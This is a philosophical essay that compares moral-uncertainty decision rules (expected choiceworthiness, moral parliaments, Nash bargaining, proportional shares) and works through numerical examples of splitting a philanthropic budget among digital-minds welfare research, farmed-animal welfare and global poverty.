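# Moral parliaments and worldview allocation applied to AI welfare, animal welfare and human causes

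## Digital minds as a cause and the problem of moral uncertainty

Digital minds are artificial systems that might matter morally for their own sake, for instance because they can suffer. The cause of AI welfare is to find out whether such systems have interests and to protect those interests if they do. It is newer than two causes it competes with for money, helping people in poverty and improving the lives of farmed animals. How a donor should divide a budget among the three depends partly on moral questions, not just factual ones. One proposal for handling the moral questions is a moral parliament, which represents each moral view as a group of delegates who vote or bargain over the budget.

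### What a grant for digital minds buys

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020), citing the charity evaluator GiveWell, puts the price of four insecticide-treated bed nets, which protect eight children from malaria for two years, at £20. Donors who care about farmed animals can fund campaigns to get hens out of cages. Donors who care about digital minds have no comparable option, because nobody knows whether any exist or what would help them. Their money funds research on these questions and helps institutions prepare for the answers.

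*Digital sentience funding opportunities* (Freitas-Groff, 2025) announced that Longview Philanthropy, The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures had formed a consortium in 2025 to fund work on digital sentience. A second round closed on 24 July 2026, and Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2026) gives a fair picture of what was eligible. Applicants could propose research on which features go along with sentience and whether AI systems have them, or on what would make an experience pleasant or unpleasant for a machine. They could test welfare measures, such as the AI company Anthropic's practice of letting its models leave a conversation. Lawyers and social scientists could work on expert panels, citizens' assemblies or "if-then" commitments. The round also offered money for public communication, and a good deal for mentorship programmes, career changes, and research fellowships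 at $55,000 to $150,000 a year. Longview expected typical project grants of between $50,000 and $2 million.

Longview Philanthropy calls the small number of people in the field the main bottleneck, and thinks research on which AI systems might be conscious is at least ten times smaller than it should be. Longview raises money for this work, so it has a reason to emphasize the need, but the field is clearly small. Its size matters because of diminishing returns, meaning that each further dollar does less good as a project receives more money. The first grants may pay for unusually good work that nobody else would fund, but by the time later grants are made there may be no one left to hire. As of January 2026, Longview's *Digital Sentience Fund* had about $2.5 million of vetted projects waiting for a donor, which a large foundation could easily cover.

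Even a donor with no moral doubts may have reason to split a budget if returns diminish. Suppose the good done in each of two causes grows with the square root of the money spent, and the first cause does three times as much good as the second at any level of spending. The best division then gives 90% to the first cause and 10% to the second. Without diminishing returns, the first cause would get everything.

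### Why the ranking turns on moral views

An illustrative donor has $1 million and three possible grants. Counting every being's welfare equally, she estimates that the farmed-animal grant would do 40 units of good, the digital-minds grant 25 and the poverty grant 10. The digital-minds figure is already discounted for the chance that no AI system is ever conscious. If she gives animals no moral weight, the animal grant falls to zero and the digital-minds grant ranks first. If she instead counts animals equally but gives AIs no moral weight, the animal grant ranks first and the digital-minds grant last. Her ranking changes with her moral weights even though her estimates of what each grant would cause stay the same.

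The zeros oversimplify slightly. Longview worries that people who wrongly believe machines are conscious could suffer economic or psychological harm, so someone who cares only about humans might still fund some research on AI consciousness. Their portfolio would be different, though, and probably smaller.

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what matters, and how much, even when the facts are known. A worldview is a set of commitments about who matters, what is good, and how to treat risk and the future. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. For example, a donor may have credence 0.6 in a worldview in which animals matter and 0.4 in one in which they do not. In a moral parliament, each worldview has a delegate weight, the share of seats or budget it receives, which usually equals the donor's credence in it.

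Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, whose position appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, think moral uncertainty should not affect what anyone does. They hold that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles, whatever she believes about them. That may be right as an account of blame, but it is little use to a donor who must decide where to give before knowing which principles are true.

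Digital minds also make it hard to separate moral doubt from factual doubt. MacAskill and colleagues describe a woman deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that she must not eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons, and she can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or what it takes to be a person. They argue that it would be odd if the right choice depended on sorting that out first. Someone wondering about a language model may similarly not know whether it feels anything, or whether feeling is what matters morally.

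### Two rules for an undecided donor

My Favourite Theory is the rule that one should follow the single worldview with the highest credence. Maximise expected choiceworthiness, or MEC, is the rule that picks the option with the highest credence-weighted average score across worldviews. "Choiceworthiness" here means the strength of the reasons for an option on a given worldview. In symbols, where p(T) is the credence in worldview T and CW(A, T) is the score of option A on that worldview:

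- My Favourite Theory: find the T with the largest p(T), then choose the A with the largest CW(A, T).
- MEC: choose the A with the largest sum, over all T, of p(T) × CW(A, T).

In an illustrative example, a donor has credence 0.55 in a worldview in which only humans count and 0.45 in one in which digital minds count as much as people. A poverty grant scores 10 on both worldviews. An AI welfare grant scores 0 on the first and 30 on the second.

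- My Favourite Theory: 0.55 beats 0.45, so the humans-only scores apply, and 10 beats 0. Poverty gets the money.
- MEC: poverty scores 10, and AI welfare scores 0.55 × 0 + 0.45 × 30 = 13.5. AI welfare gets the money.

My Favourite Theory is simple and doesn't require comparing one worldview's scores with another's, but it has few supporters. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person has 49% credence that the members of some animal species matter, and can do something that slightly benefits one human while massively harming the animals. Under this rule she should go ahead, which looks reckless.

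The rule of following one's favourite theory also depends on how one counts theories. A donor might have 0.4 credence that only humans count and 0.6 that every sentient being counts, so the sentient view is her favourite. She then divides that view evenly into two versions, one on which two identical copies of a digital mind count twice and one on which they count once. Each version gets 0.3, so the humans-only view becomes her favourite, though she is exactly as confident as before that animals matter. MacAskill and colleagues press this objection with a similar example. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended the rule, replied that two theories are the same only if they could never disagree in practice. But on that definition most people's favourite will be a very specific theory in which they have little credence. Gustafsson later gave up the rule for a different reason, which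 is that over a series of choices it can lead to a result that is worse in expectation on every theory the person takes seriously.

The case for MEC rests on an analogy with ordinary risk. Someone who has not looked up the thousandth digit of pi should pay up to ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the digit is 7, even though the answer is a matter of necessity, not chance. MacAskill and colleagues see no reason to treat uncertainty about moral truths differently. They also warn against using the rule to settle questions too easily. A popular argument holds that eating meat risks a grave wrong while vegetarianism risks none, so even a small credence in animals' moral status settles the matter. They answer that a strict diet takes time and money that could save lives, so it carries a moral risk of its own if duties to the poor are strong. The same objection applies to "AIs might matter,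 so fund AI welfare". The money could go to other causes, so the donor still needs credences and stakes for all three.

### Putting worldviews on one scale

The 13.5 above depends on treating a point on the humans-only worldview as worth the same as a point on the inclusive one. Putting the scores of different moral theories on a common scale is called intertheoretic comparison, and MEC requires it.

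A theory's scores have no fixed unit, which is a problem for averaging them across theories. If all its scores were multiplied by a thousand, the theory would still rank every option, and every gamble between options, the same way. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) describes an agent with one third of her credence in Kantian ethics and two thirds in utilitarianism, who could tell a small lie to avoid awkwardness. In Baker's illustrative scores, lying gets −100 from Kantian ethics and 2 from utilitarianism, while honesty gets 10 and 1. The weighted averages are −32 for lying and 4 for honesty, so she tells the truth. If the Kantian scores were a hundred times smaller, she would lie.

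Sceptics such as Brian Hedden conclude that value cannot be compared across worldviews. MacAskill and colleagues think it often can, most clearly when the worldviews disagree only about who counts. For example, a utilitarian who counts only humans and one who also counts animals seem to value a human life equally. If a world holds 100 humans and 800 animals, and the second utilitarian values each animal at half a human, that world would naturally score 100 on the first view and 500 on the second.

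Yet even these cases allow more than one answer. MacAskill and colleagues start from an ordinary view on which a unit of human welfare is worth 10,000 and a unit of animal welfare is worth 1. Someone who becomes convinced that the two are equal could raise the animal value to 10,000 or lower the human value to 1. Both views are coherent, and they think one may reasonably have credence in either. The table applies their figures to a donor who divides her credence evenly between the ordinary view and one version of equality. It assumes, for illustration, that a dollar buys 100 times as much animal welfare as human welfare.

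| Version of equality | 1 unit of human welfare | 100 units of animal welfare | Better grant under MEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals raised to the human level | 10,000 | 500,050 | Animals, by a factor of 50 |
| Humans lowered to the animal level | 5,000.5 | 100 | Humans, by a factor of 50 |

Both rows use the same credences and facts. Most people will find the first version more natural, because learning that pigs matter does not usually mean learning that people don't. But a donor who chooses it for that reason is relying on a moral argument that the rule does not provide.

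### Fanaticism

Even with a common scale, MEC is vulnerable to fanaticism, in which a worldview with very low credence can determine the decision because its stakes are enormous. For the donor choosing between a poverty grant worth 10 and an AI welfare grant worth 30 if digital minds count, MEC favors the AI welfare grant when her credence that they count is above one third. If that grant would be worth 30,000, the threshold falls to one in 3,000, and if it would be worth ten million, the threshold falls to one in a million.

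Infinite stakes cause a worse problem. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, a man called Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism and has 1% credence in a morality on which lying is infinitely wrong. The average score for lying is therefore minus infinity, so if he follows the rule of maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC), he lets ten people die. But he should also have some tiny credence that failing to save them is infinitely wrong. Both options then have an infinite expected loss, and the rule gives no answer. MacAskill and colleagues admit that this "simply breaks MEC". Their main reply is that ordinary decision theory has the same difficulty with tiny chances of enormous outcomes, and that whatever solves it there will probably solve it here.

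Baker doubts that the standard solution, a ceiling on how good or bad anything can be, will carry over to moral uncertainty. An individual might accept a ceiling on her own preferences, but a morally uncertain person has to allow for theories without one, most obviously total welfarism, on which each additional happy or miserable being counts as much as the last. A second proposal is to rescale all theories so that each has the same spread of scores. This stops any one theory from dominating, but Baker objects that it discards the information about stakes that was the reason for preferring MEC to My Favourite Theory. The objection looks right. MacAskill and colleagues rescale only theories that cannot be compared directly, so they would not rescale worldviews that differ only over who counts.

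### Why digital minds are a hard case

Disagreements about digital minds are often about who matters morally, and the stakes have no obvious upper limit. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin give three reasons for this in *Digital Minds*. Software is easy to copy, so the first conscious system could quickly become a vast population. Electronic circuits are much faster than neurons, so a digital mind might conceivably live through many lifetimes of experience in a few hours. Individual systems might also be capable of more intense pleasure or pain than any animal.

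The moral status of all these beings is uncertain for several reasons. Some theories of consciousness rule out digital minds, though estimates of the probability that AI systems are or will be conscious are rarely zero. A machine might also have some of the traits that occur together in animals and lack others. It could be conscious without feeling anything as good or bad, or pursue goals without being conscious, and philosophers disagree about which of these would be enough for it to have a welfare. The raising-or-lowering problem from the table also applies, and it is unclear what to count as one individual.

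Moral theories also disagree about population size. In an example from Hedden that MacAskill and colleagues discuss, a population of 6 billion quadruples while its average happiness halves. This is a large gain on total utilitarianism, because total happiness doubles, but a loss on average utilitarianism. If one unit of total happiness equals one unit of average happiness, MEC favours the larger population unless the agent is more than 99.99999999% sure of the average view. Hedden was writing about people, who multiply slowly, but anyone who can copy digital minds could face a similar choice within a single budget cycle.

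Accepting MEC does not commit a donor to giving everything to AI welfare, because some of the large stakes count against doing so. Mogensen and colleagues note that if AI systems are not conscious, concern for them wastes effort, and that extending moral consideration to the most advanced systems could make them harder to keep safe, raising the risk of catastrophe. It could also strengthen the case for building them slowly. A fanatical donor would therefore need to know whether a given grant is likely to help or harm before she could use the size of the stakes to guide her giving, and that is very hard to know for a cause that has so far mainly produced research.

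## How moral theories could vote or bargain

A donor who follows MEC has to put her worldviews on one scale, and a worldview she barely believes may then determine where all her money goes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the moral parliament to avoid both problems. Delegates for each moral theory negotiate and vote, and the donor does what they decide. A theory with 5% of her credence gets 5% of the seats, however high its stakes.

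Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, trace the idea of a moral parliament to 2006, but Bostrom first published it in 2009, in a short, informal blog post. The post did not specify which deals delegates may make, who proposes the options, or whether the parliament meets for each decision or once for all of them. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, called the model "under-specified" and invited readers to formalise it together.

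The missing details matter because a parliament can reproduce almost any decision rule. Newberry and Ord point out that My Favourite Theory amounts to a parliament in which the largest party decides everything. MEC amounts to one in which delegates score every option and the highest total wins, with no deals or strategic voting. So a donor who decides to follow a moral parliament has settled very little until she chooses its rules.

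### Voting as if by lottery

Newberry and Ord tentatively recommend a rule called proportional chances voting. It works like this:

1. Each theory takes its seats. In a parliament of 100, a credence of 0.6 is worth 60.
2. The delegates negotiate. They can trade a vote on one motion for a vote on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise.
3. Each delegate votes for one option.
4. A lottery picks the winner, and each option's chance equals its share of the votes. An option with 10 votes out of 100 wins one time in ten.

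A case from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, helps show why the delegates would compromise. Abdullah runs a grant programme and has four applications. He divides his credence between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. The applications score as follows under each theory.

| Proposal | All sentient creatures count | Only humans count |
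|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Local eradication of a human disease, with some harm to animals | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah has credence 0.6 in the humans-only view. Under majority rule, its 60 delegates vote for cash transfers and can ignore everyone else. Under proportional chances, if all the delegates vote for their favourites, cash transfers win with probability 0.6 and the leaflets with probability 0.4. The humans-only delegates can then expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points, and the others 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14. Disease eradication would give them 9 and 15, so both groups do better by agreeing to vote for it.

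Newberry and Ord prefer the rule to majority voting largely because it gives even a large majority a reason to bargain. Each vote adds to an option's chance of winning, so the majority wants to persuade the minority not to vote for options the majority dislikes. Under majority voting, 51% of the votes decide the outcome, and the other 49% have nothing to offer.

A lottery might select an option that almost none of the donor's delegates supported. To avoid this, Newberry and Ord have the delegates negotiate and vote in the belief that a lottery will follow, but the donor takes the option with the most votes. Members of a real parliament would come to realize this, but the donor can stipulate that her imaginary delegates never do.

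The trick helps only if a compromise is available. If Abdullah could choose only between the cash transfers and the leaflets, cash transfers would win the vote 60 to 40, and the parliament would have followed his favourite theory. A minority worldview that shares no common ground with the majority gets nothing, which the lottery was meant to prevent.

Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that vertebrates matter too, 10% that all animals do, including clams, and 20% in an absolute prohibition on pork. Under My Favourite Theory, she would order the pork pie. If she chose the meal most likely to be permissible, she would order linguine with clams, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on lentil curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. That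 sounds right, but it is a guess, because they do not model the bargaining. A donor with a harder case would have to guess as well.

There is also some experimental evidence that voting alone does not produce compromise. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) describes software agents that learned by trial and error to act on the votes of two theories. In one test, an agent could push a large man in front of a trolley, flip a switch, or do nothing. Utilitarianism counted all harms, while a deontological theory counted only harms the agent caused and rated pushing as worse than switching. Flipping the switch was the obvious compromise, but the agent almost never chose it. Instead, whichever theory had slightly more credence completely determined the outcome. Compromises appeared when the experimenters trained each side against an unknown adversary, which fits Newberry and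 Ord's assumption that it helps if delegates don't know how the vote will really work.

### Bargaining by formula

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt drop the voting and treat moral uncertainty purely as a bargaining problem. They use a solution that John Nash, one of the founders of game theory, published in 1950, in a version that lets the parties have unequal power. For each theory i, let u_i be the score of an option on that theory, p_i the donor's credence in the theory, and d_i the score, on the same theory, of what happens if nobody reaches a deal. Together the d_i make up the disagreement point. Nash bargaining picks the option that maximises

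(u_1 − d_1)^p_1 × (u_2 − d_2)^p_2 × … × (u_n − d_n)^p_n

and it considers only options that leave no theory worse off than the disagreement point.

Each bracket is the gain from a deal according to one theory. Since the formula multiplies the gains, an option with no gain on one of the theories gives a product of zero, and balanced options tend to win. Suppose three options score (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) on two theories and the disagreement point is (0, 0). Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the middle option wins for any credence in the first theory between 0.3 and 0.7.

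The formula can also justify splitting a budget. Suppose a donor has credence p in a theory that only poverty matters and 1 − p in a theory that only animals matter. If he gives a fraction x to poverty and the rest to animals, and the good done is proportional to the money, the two theories' gains are proportional to x and 1 − x. Under the formula, he maximises x^p × (1 − x)^(1 − p). The slope of its logarithm is p/x − (1 − p)/(1 − x), which is zero when x = p. With credence 0.7 in the poverty theory, 70% of the money goes to poverty. Under MEC, all of it would go to one cause unless the two tied.

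Rescaling a theory's scores doesn't change which option Nash bargaining selects. Suppose the donor has a credence of 0.1 in her digital-minds worldview and multiplies all its scores by a thousand. Both u and d grow a thousandfold, so the gain u − d does too, and the whole product grows by a factor of 1,000^0.1, or about 2. This factor is the same for every option, so the option with the highest product stays the same. Adding a constant to a theory's scores doesn't change the result either, because the constant cancels in u − d. In Baker's case of the small lie, MEC gave opposite answers depending on the size of the Kantian scores. Nash bargaining gives the same answer however those scores are scaled, so nobody has to decide how a Kantian point compares with a utilitarian one.

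The exponents also solve My Favourite Theory's counting problem. If a donor splits her 0.6 credence in a sentient-beings view evenly between two versions that agree about the available options, the formula contains x^0.3 × x^0.3, which equals x^0.6. Proportional chances voting also avoids the problem, since 60 delegates have 60 votes however they are divided into parties.

But a rule that ignores the size of a theory's scores can also ignore stakes that seem to matter. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe someone who only slightly prefers the taste of meat, and who has 60% credence that eating it is fine and 40% credence that it is on a par with cannibalism. Most people would tell her to skip the meat. With two options, and a disagreement point that gives each theory its worst available score, Nash bargaining gives a 0.6 probability of eating it, and would do so even if the two theories' stakes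 were reversed.

### What happens without a deal

Everything in the formula depends on d, and an imaginary negotiation has no actual breakdown to observe. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several candidates for the disagreement point:

- The "anti-utopia" point gives each theory the lowest score it could get from the available options.
- The "random dictator" point is a lottery in which each theory gets its favourite option with probability equal to its credence.
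- An outside option, such as doing nothing, sets d without reference to the other options.

The choice can change which grant wins. Here are Abdullah's four applications again, with the illustrative credence of 0.6 in the humans-only view and the added assumption that funding nothing scores 0 on both theories. The scores come from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, but the arithmetic is new.

| Disagreement point | All sentient creatures count | Only humans count | Nash bargaining picks |
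|---|---|---|---|
| Worst scores among all four applications | −50 | 0 | Cash transfers |
| Worst scores with the rat research left out | 10 | 0 | Disease eradication |
| Random dictator | 14 | 6 | Disease eradication, with a 1% chance of leaflets |
| Funding nothing | 0 | 0 | Disease eradication |

Nobody would fund the rat research, because cash transfers beat it on both theories, but including it as an option changes the winner. With d at −50, the all-sentient delegates gain 60 points from cash transfers and 65 from disease eradication. The proportional difference is small, so their preference for disease eradication carries little weight. Without the rat research, the gains become 0 and 5, which rules out cash transfers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that an option that loses to another on every theory should not affect the result. They suggest taking the worst scores only from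 options on the Pareto frontier, meaning those for which no other option is at least as good on every theory and better on at least one.

The disagreement point also determines how well bargaining resists fanaticism. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects can't suffer but has read that about 10^19 of them are alive at any time. Under MEC, even a tiny credence that insects can suffer is enough to make her devote her life to helping them. Bargaining usually gives the theory she doubts little influence, unless the disagreement point is terrible according to the theory she believes and only slightly bad according to the one she doubts.

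A hypothetical donor can have the same problem with digital minds. She has credence 0.99 that only humans count and 0.01 that digital minds count too. On the first view, spending everything on poverty scores 10 and spending everything on AI welfare scores 0. On the second, the scores are 0 and 100. If a breakdown of talks (the disagreement point) scores 0 on both views, AI welfare gets 1% of the budget. If it scores −2,000 on the humans-only view and still 0 on the other, AI welfare gets the whole budget, because the humans-only delegates have so much to lose from a breakdown that they accept almost anything.

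Threats would work the same way if delegates could make them. A delegate who could promise to do something dreadful if talks failed would lower the others' d and get a better deal. None of these proposals gives delegates that power, because the donor sets the disagreement point herself. Newberry and Ord suggest a similar solution to the problem that delegates might lie about their preferences, as voters do under most systems. They say that one could stipulate the problem away, since the parliament is imaginary.

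Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that talk of theories bargaining is "only metaphorical" and that their task is to find a disagreement point that yields satisfactory verdicts. That is a fair way to build a theory, but a donor can't then justify a split to a sceptic by saying the delegates would agree to it, because their agreement depends on a disagreement point the donor picked for its acceptable results.

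### One grant at a time or the whole budget

Bargaining has a further difficulty, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the problem of small worlds. Suppose Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people. She splits her credence equally between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. On total utilitarianism, killing one is slightly better than letting two die, and the extinction grant is much better than the homeless grant. On common-sense morality, killing one is much worse, and the homeless grant is slightly better. The table gives the total utilitarian score first.

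| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk | +10, −10 | +9, +9 |
| Homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, +10 |

If the delegates bargain over both decisions together, each side gives way on the one it cares less about. Jenny lets two die, funds work on extinction risk, and scores 9 on both theories. If they bargain over each decision separately, they have nothing to trade, and under the formula Jenny flips a fair coin for each. Each of the four outcomes has a one in four chance, and her expected score on both theories is 0.

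When worldviews bargain, the outcome can depend on which decisions they consider together, a problem philanthropists often face. A foundation that bargains over its AI welfare grants in March and its poverty grants in September may do worse, on every worldview it takes seriously, than one that bargains over both at once. Bargaining over every decision together would avoid the loss, but nobody can list every choice they will ever face, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that any narrower grouping looks arbitrary. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) avoids this problem as long as the decisions are separable, because it can add up expected scores one decision at a time.

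Newberry and Ord's parliament has the same difficulty, and voting adds another. Suppose three blocs each hold a third of the seats, and they rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so the parliament's preferences form a cycle. If it takes decisions one by one, it can make a series of choices that every delegate likes less than some other series. Newberry and Ord think this is nearly unavoidable for a parliament that avoids fanaticism, and they suggest convening it for decisions that seem important and reasonably well defined. The advice is sensible, but two donors with identical beliefs could follow it and give to different causes.

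The timing of a deal matters too. In *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*, a 2019 forum thread, Wei Dai complained that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had not addressed what he saw as "a central open problem" for moral parliaments. He asked whether delegates should keep the bargains they would have made before learning how much our universe can hold. The same issue comes up with digital minds. Before anyone knows whether machines can feel, a delegate who cares only about humans and one who cares about digital minds could both gain from a bet. The second would give up her share if machines turn out to feel nothing, and get a larger one if billions of them might suffer. A donor who already leans towards an answer has to decide whether to honour a bet that nobody made. If she does, a discovery that digital minds are possible would raise the AI welfare budget by more than the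 change in her credences alone would.

### Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's verdict

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare Nash bargaining with the version of MEC that first rescales every theory to the same spread of scores. This version also avoids direct comparisons between theories. Baker's objection that information about stakes is lost applies to both methods, so it doesn't favor either. An unfundable application can also distort the rescaled averages, and the remedy is again to count only options on the Pareto frontier.

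They find bargaining worse in two respects, the problem of small worlds and the way it justifies splitting a budget. The formula uses only the expected score on each theory. If returns are constant, it therefore ranks giving 70% to poverty and 30% to animals equally with a lottery that gives poverty everything with probability 0.7 and animals everything otherwise. People drawn to splitting would probably not be as happy with the lottery. Strangely, the formula guards against being wrong about which theory is true but ignores ordinary factual risk. It can rate an action with an even chance of a very good or very bad outcome on every theory as equal to one with a certain, middling outcome.

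Bargaining is less prone to fanaticism, though it isn't immune. In their 2019 working paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of MEC. In the journal version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they called it an open question which was better.

The case against bargaining may be weaker than it looks. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) cites unpublished work by Lloyd arguing that the rescaled version of MEC also has a small-worlds problem. This is plausible because the spread of a theory's scores depends on which options are being compared. The objection about drawing lots still applies, though, and it is directly relevant to donors who want to split their donations.

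### Giving each worldview its share

Kaczmarek and colleagues start from the intuition in favour of splitting and build a theory to fit it. In their example, Jane plans to give away her fortune and takes two moral theories seriously. On one, the money should go to deworming pills for distant children, and on the other, it should go to local soup kitchens. Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should divide it in proportion to her credences in the theories, a principle they call Proportionality. They say that many people share the intuition and that some very large donors, including Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, already seem to act on it.

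MEC leads to a different split for Jane. Suppose she has 60% credence that a dollar for deworming does five times as much good as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40% credence in the reverse. If she gives d per cent of her money to deworming, the expected score is 0.6 × (100 + 4d) + 0.4 × (500 − 4d), or 260 + 0.8d. This is highest when d is 100, so under MEC she gives nothing to soup kitchens. The result would be the same if her credence in deworming were 51%.

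Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, a 2022 working paper for the Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation that studies wellbeing, discusses a similar case in which 60% of a person's donations would go to global health. The two theories agree about where she should work, what she should eat and what sort of friend she should be, and disagree only about charity. A gamble is no better than a sure donation of the same expected size on either theory. The two sides have nothing to trade elsewhere in her life, so the small-worlds problem cannot arise. Real worldviews rarely agree on so much, since someone who gives weight to animals, for example, will probably also have views about what to eat.

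Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, reaches a related view by imagining a negotiation inside one person. Agents for each theory receive her resources in proportion to her credence in that theory, then bargain over what to do with them. The 2025 paper develops both ideas into the Moral Marketplace Theory. Each delegate owns a share of the budget and may spend it as she likes. Two delegates sign a contract only if both gain from it, and if several contracts are possible, the Nash formula determines which one they sign. The disagreement point is the outcome in which every delegate spends her share on her favourite option.

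Their example of a useful contract involves a donor split equally between total utilitarianism, which holds that creating happy people is good, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating anyone is a serious wrong. If each delegate spends her half of the budget on her favourite charity, one half pays for fertility treatment and the other for contraception, and the two cancel out. Both delegates see some good in malaria nets. If f, c and m are the fractions of the budget that go to fertility treatment, contraception and malaria nets, the utilitarian's score is 10f − 10c + 3m and the anti-natalist's is −10f + 10c + 3m. Both score 0 if they spend their halves separately. The product of their gains is therefore 9m² − 100(f − c)², which is largest when the whole budget goes to malaria nets.

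A donor could face the same conflict over digital minds. One of her worldviews might favour creating vast numbers of happy ones, while another might favour creating none until people understand them better. Funding both aims would waste money, but the delegates for the two worldviews might well agree to fund research on machine welfare.

The marketplace also suits a young field that can't yet absorb much money. An AI welfare delegate with 10% of a $100 million budget would have $10 million, four times the value of the vetted projects awaiting funding at Longview in January 2026. She could lend most of it to the poverty delegate this year in return for a larger share later, which a strict proportional split would not allow.

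The starting shares are the most contestable part of the theory. Kaczmarek and colleagues justify them by analogy with a market, where people bring property they already own. They contrast this with Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's approach of picking whichever disagreement point gives good results. But people in a market acquired their property through work, purchase or inheritance, and a moral theory has no such history. The claim that 30% credence entitles a theory to 30% of the money is close to the conclusion they set out to defend. It is simple and may still be the fairest default, but the analogy gives someone who believes in MEC little reason to accept it.

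The disagreement point that Kaczmarek and colleagues propose is also less distinctive than they suggest. If the good done rises in proportion to spending, a proportional split gives every theory the same expected score as the random dictator's lottery, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had already considered. The scores differ when returns diminish. Suppose two equally credible theories each value donations to only one charity, a different one in each case, and the good done grows with the square root of the money. Giving each charity half the budget gives each theory a score of about 0.71, whereas a coin toss for the whole budget gives each an expected score of 0.5. So Kaczmarek and colleagues can explain why most people would rather split than toss a coin when returns diminish, but not when returns are constant.

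Their version of the Nash formula brings back the problem of counting theories. It leaves out the credence exponents because credence already fixes the shares. They describe this difference as unimportant for their purposes, but it matters when there are contracts to choose between. Suppose a humans-only delegate and an all-sentient delegate are choosing between two deals. The first deal gives the humans-only delegate a gain of 4 and the all-sentient delegate a gain of 2, while the second gives them 2 and 3.5. The products are 8 and 7, so the first deal wins. If the all-sentient view is divided into two versions that agree about both deals, the products become 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 and 2 × 3.5 × 3.5 = 24.5. The second deal then wins, although the donor's beliefs have not changed. Putting the exponents back would solve this, but credence would then count twice, once in the shares and again in the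 bargaining.

Threats are also a more natural worry in a market than in a parliament, because the delegates have money and may spend it as they like. A delegate for digital minds could threaten to pay for a campaign to give chatbots legal rights, which the humans-only delegate considers harmful, unless he gives her part of his share. Kaczmarek and colleagues exclude such threats by defining the disagreement point as what each delegate would do if she simply followed her theory. A donor should probably exclude them too, because otherwise theories that permit extortion would do better than theories that forbid it, for reasons unrelated to whether they are true. But the donor then has to settle one moral question herself before the delegates bargain.

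Some choices can't be divided, such as whether to push a man in front of a trolley or leave him alone. For these, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each delegate a lottery ticket with a chance of winning equal to her theory's credence, and letting the delegates make contracts before the draw. Someone with 10% credence that she should push the man would then have a 10% chance of doing it. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Their alternative is to choose the option with the highest chance of winning, which is close to Newberry and Ord's trick and has the same weakness when no compromise exists.

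One proposed reply to the small-worlds problem is that a person's options should be the plans she is capable of deciding on at the time. Jenny can easily consider both decisions at once, so she should bargain over them together, which gives the better result. This rule is less arbitrary than letting her choose which decisions to group. But what an institution can decide on depends on how it is organised. A foundation with a single annual budget meeting can bargain across all its causes, while one with three independent programme teams can't, even if both hold the same moral views.

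### Low credence and high stakes

Kaczmarek and colleagues count resistance to fanaticism among the theory's advantages. Their example is a donor who is confident that he should buy bed nets but has seen evidence that an "Against Hell Foundation" reliably converts people to a religion he almost entirely disbelieves. According to that religion, saving a soul is worth astronomically more than saving a life. Under MEC, the foundation may get his whole budget. In the marketplace, the religion's delegate gets a small share of the budget, and that share stays the same even if the value of a soul is multiplied by ten or by a billion.

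They apply the same reasoning to how much morality can demand. George is saving for his dream car when a charity writes to say that the money could save a child's life. He mostly believes that giving it away is admirable but optional, but he has a small credence in Peter Singer's view that he must. Donating is certain to be permissible and keeping the money might be gravely wrong, so MEC seems to favour donating all of it. In the marketplace, he may give only the fraction that matches his credence in Singer's view and spend the rest on the car.

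Proportional shares can give a worldview too much or too little. Because every share is guaranteed, a foundation with $100 million and one-in-a-thousand credence in the religion would owe the Against Hell Foundation $100,000 unless its delegate could find something better to trade it for. MEC would at least stop the gift if the possible benefit were modest. The cap also applies to serious possibilities as well as silly ones. If a donor has 2% credence in a worldview on which digital minds count and their suffering could exceed that of every animal alive, AI welfare gets 2% of her money, the same as if only a handful of digital minds could ever exist. Someone who thinks the woman choosing dinner should skip the meat because of a 40% chance that it is like cannibalism already accepts that stakes should count for something, but neither proportional shares nor a rescaled MEC gives a precise answer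 about how much.

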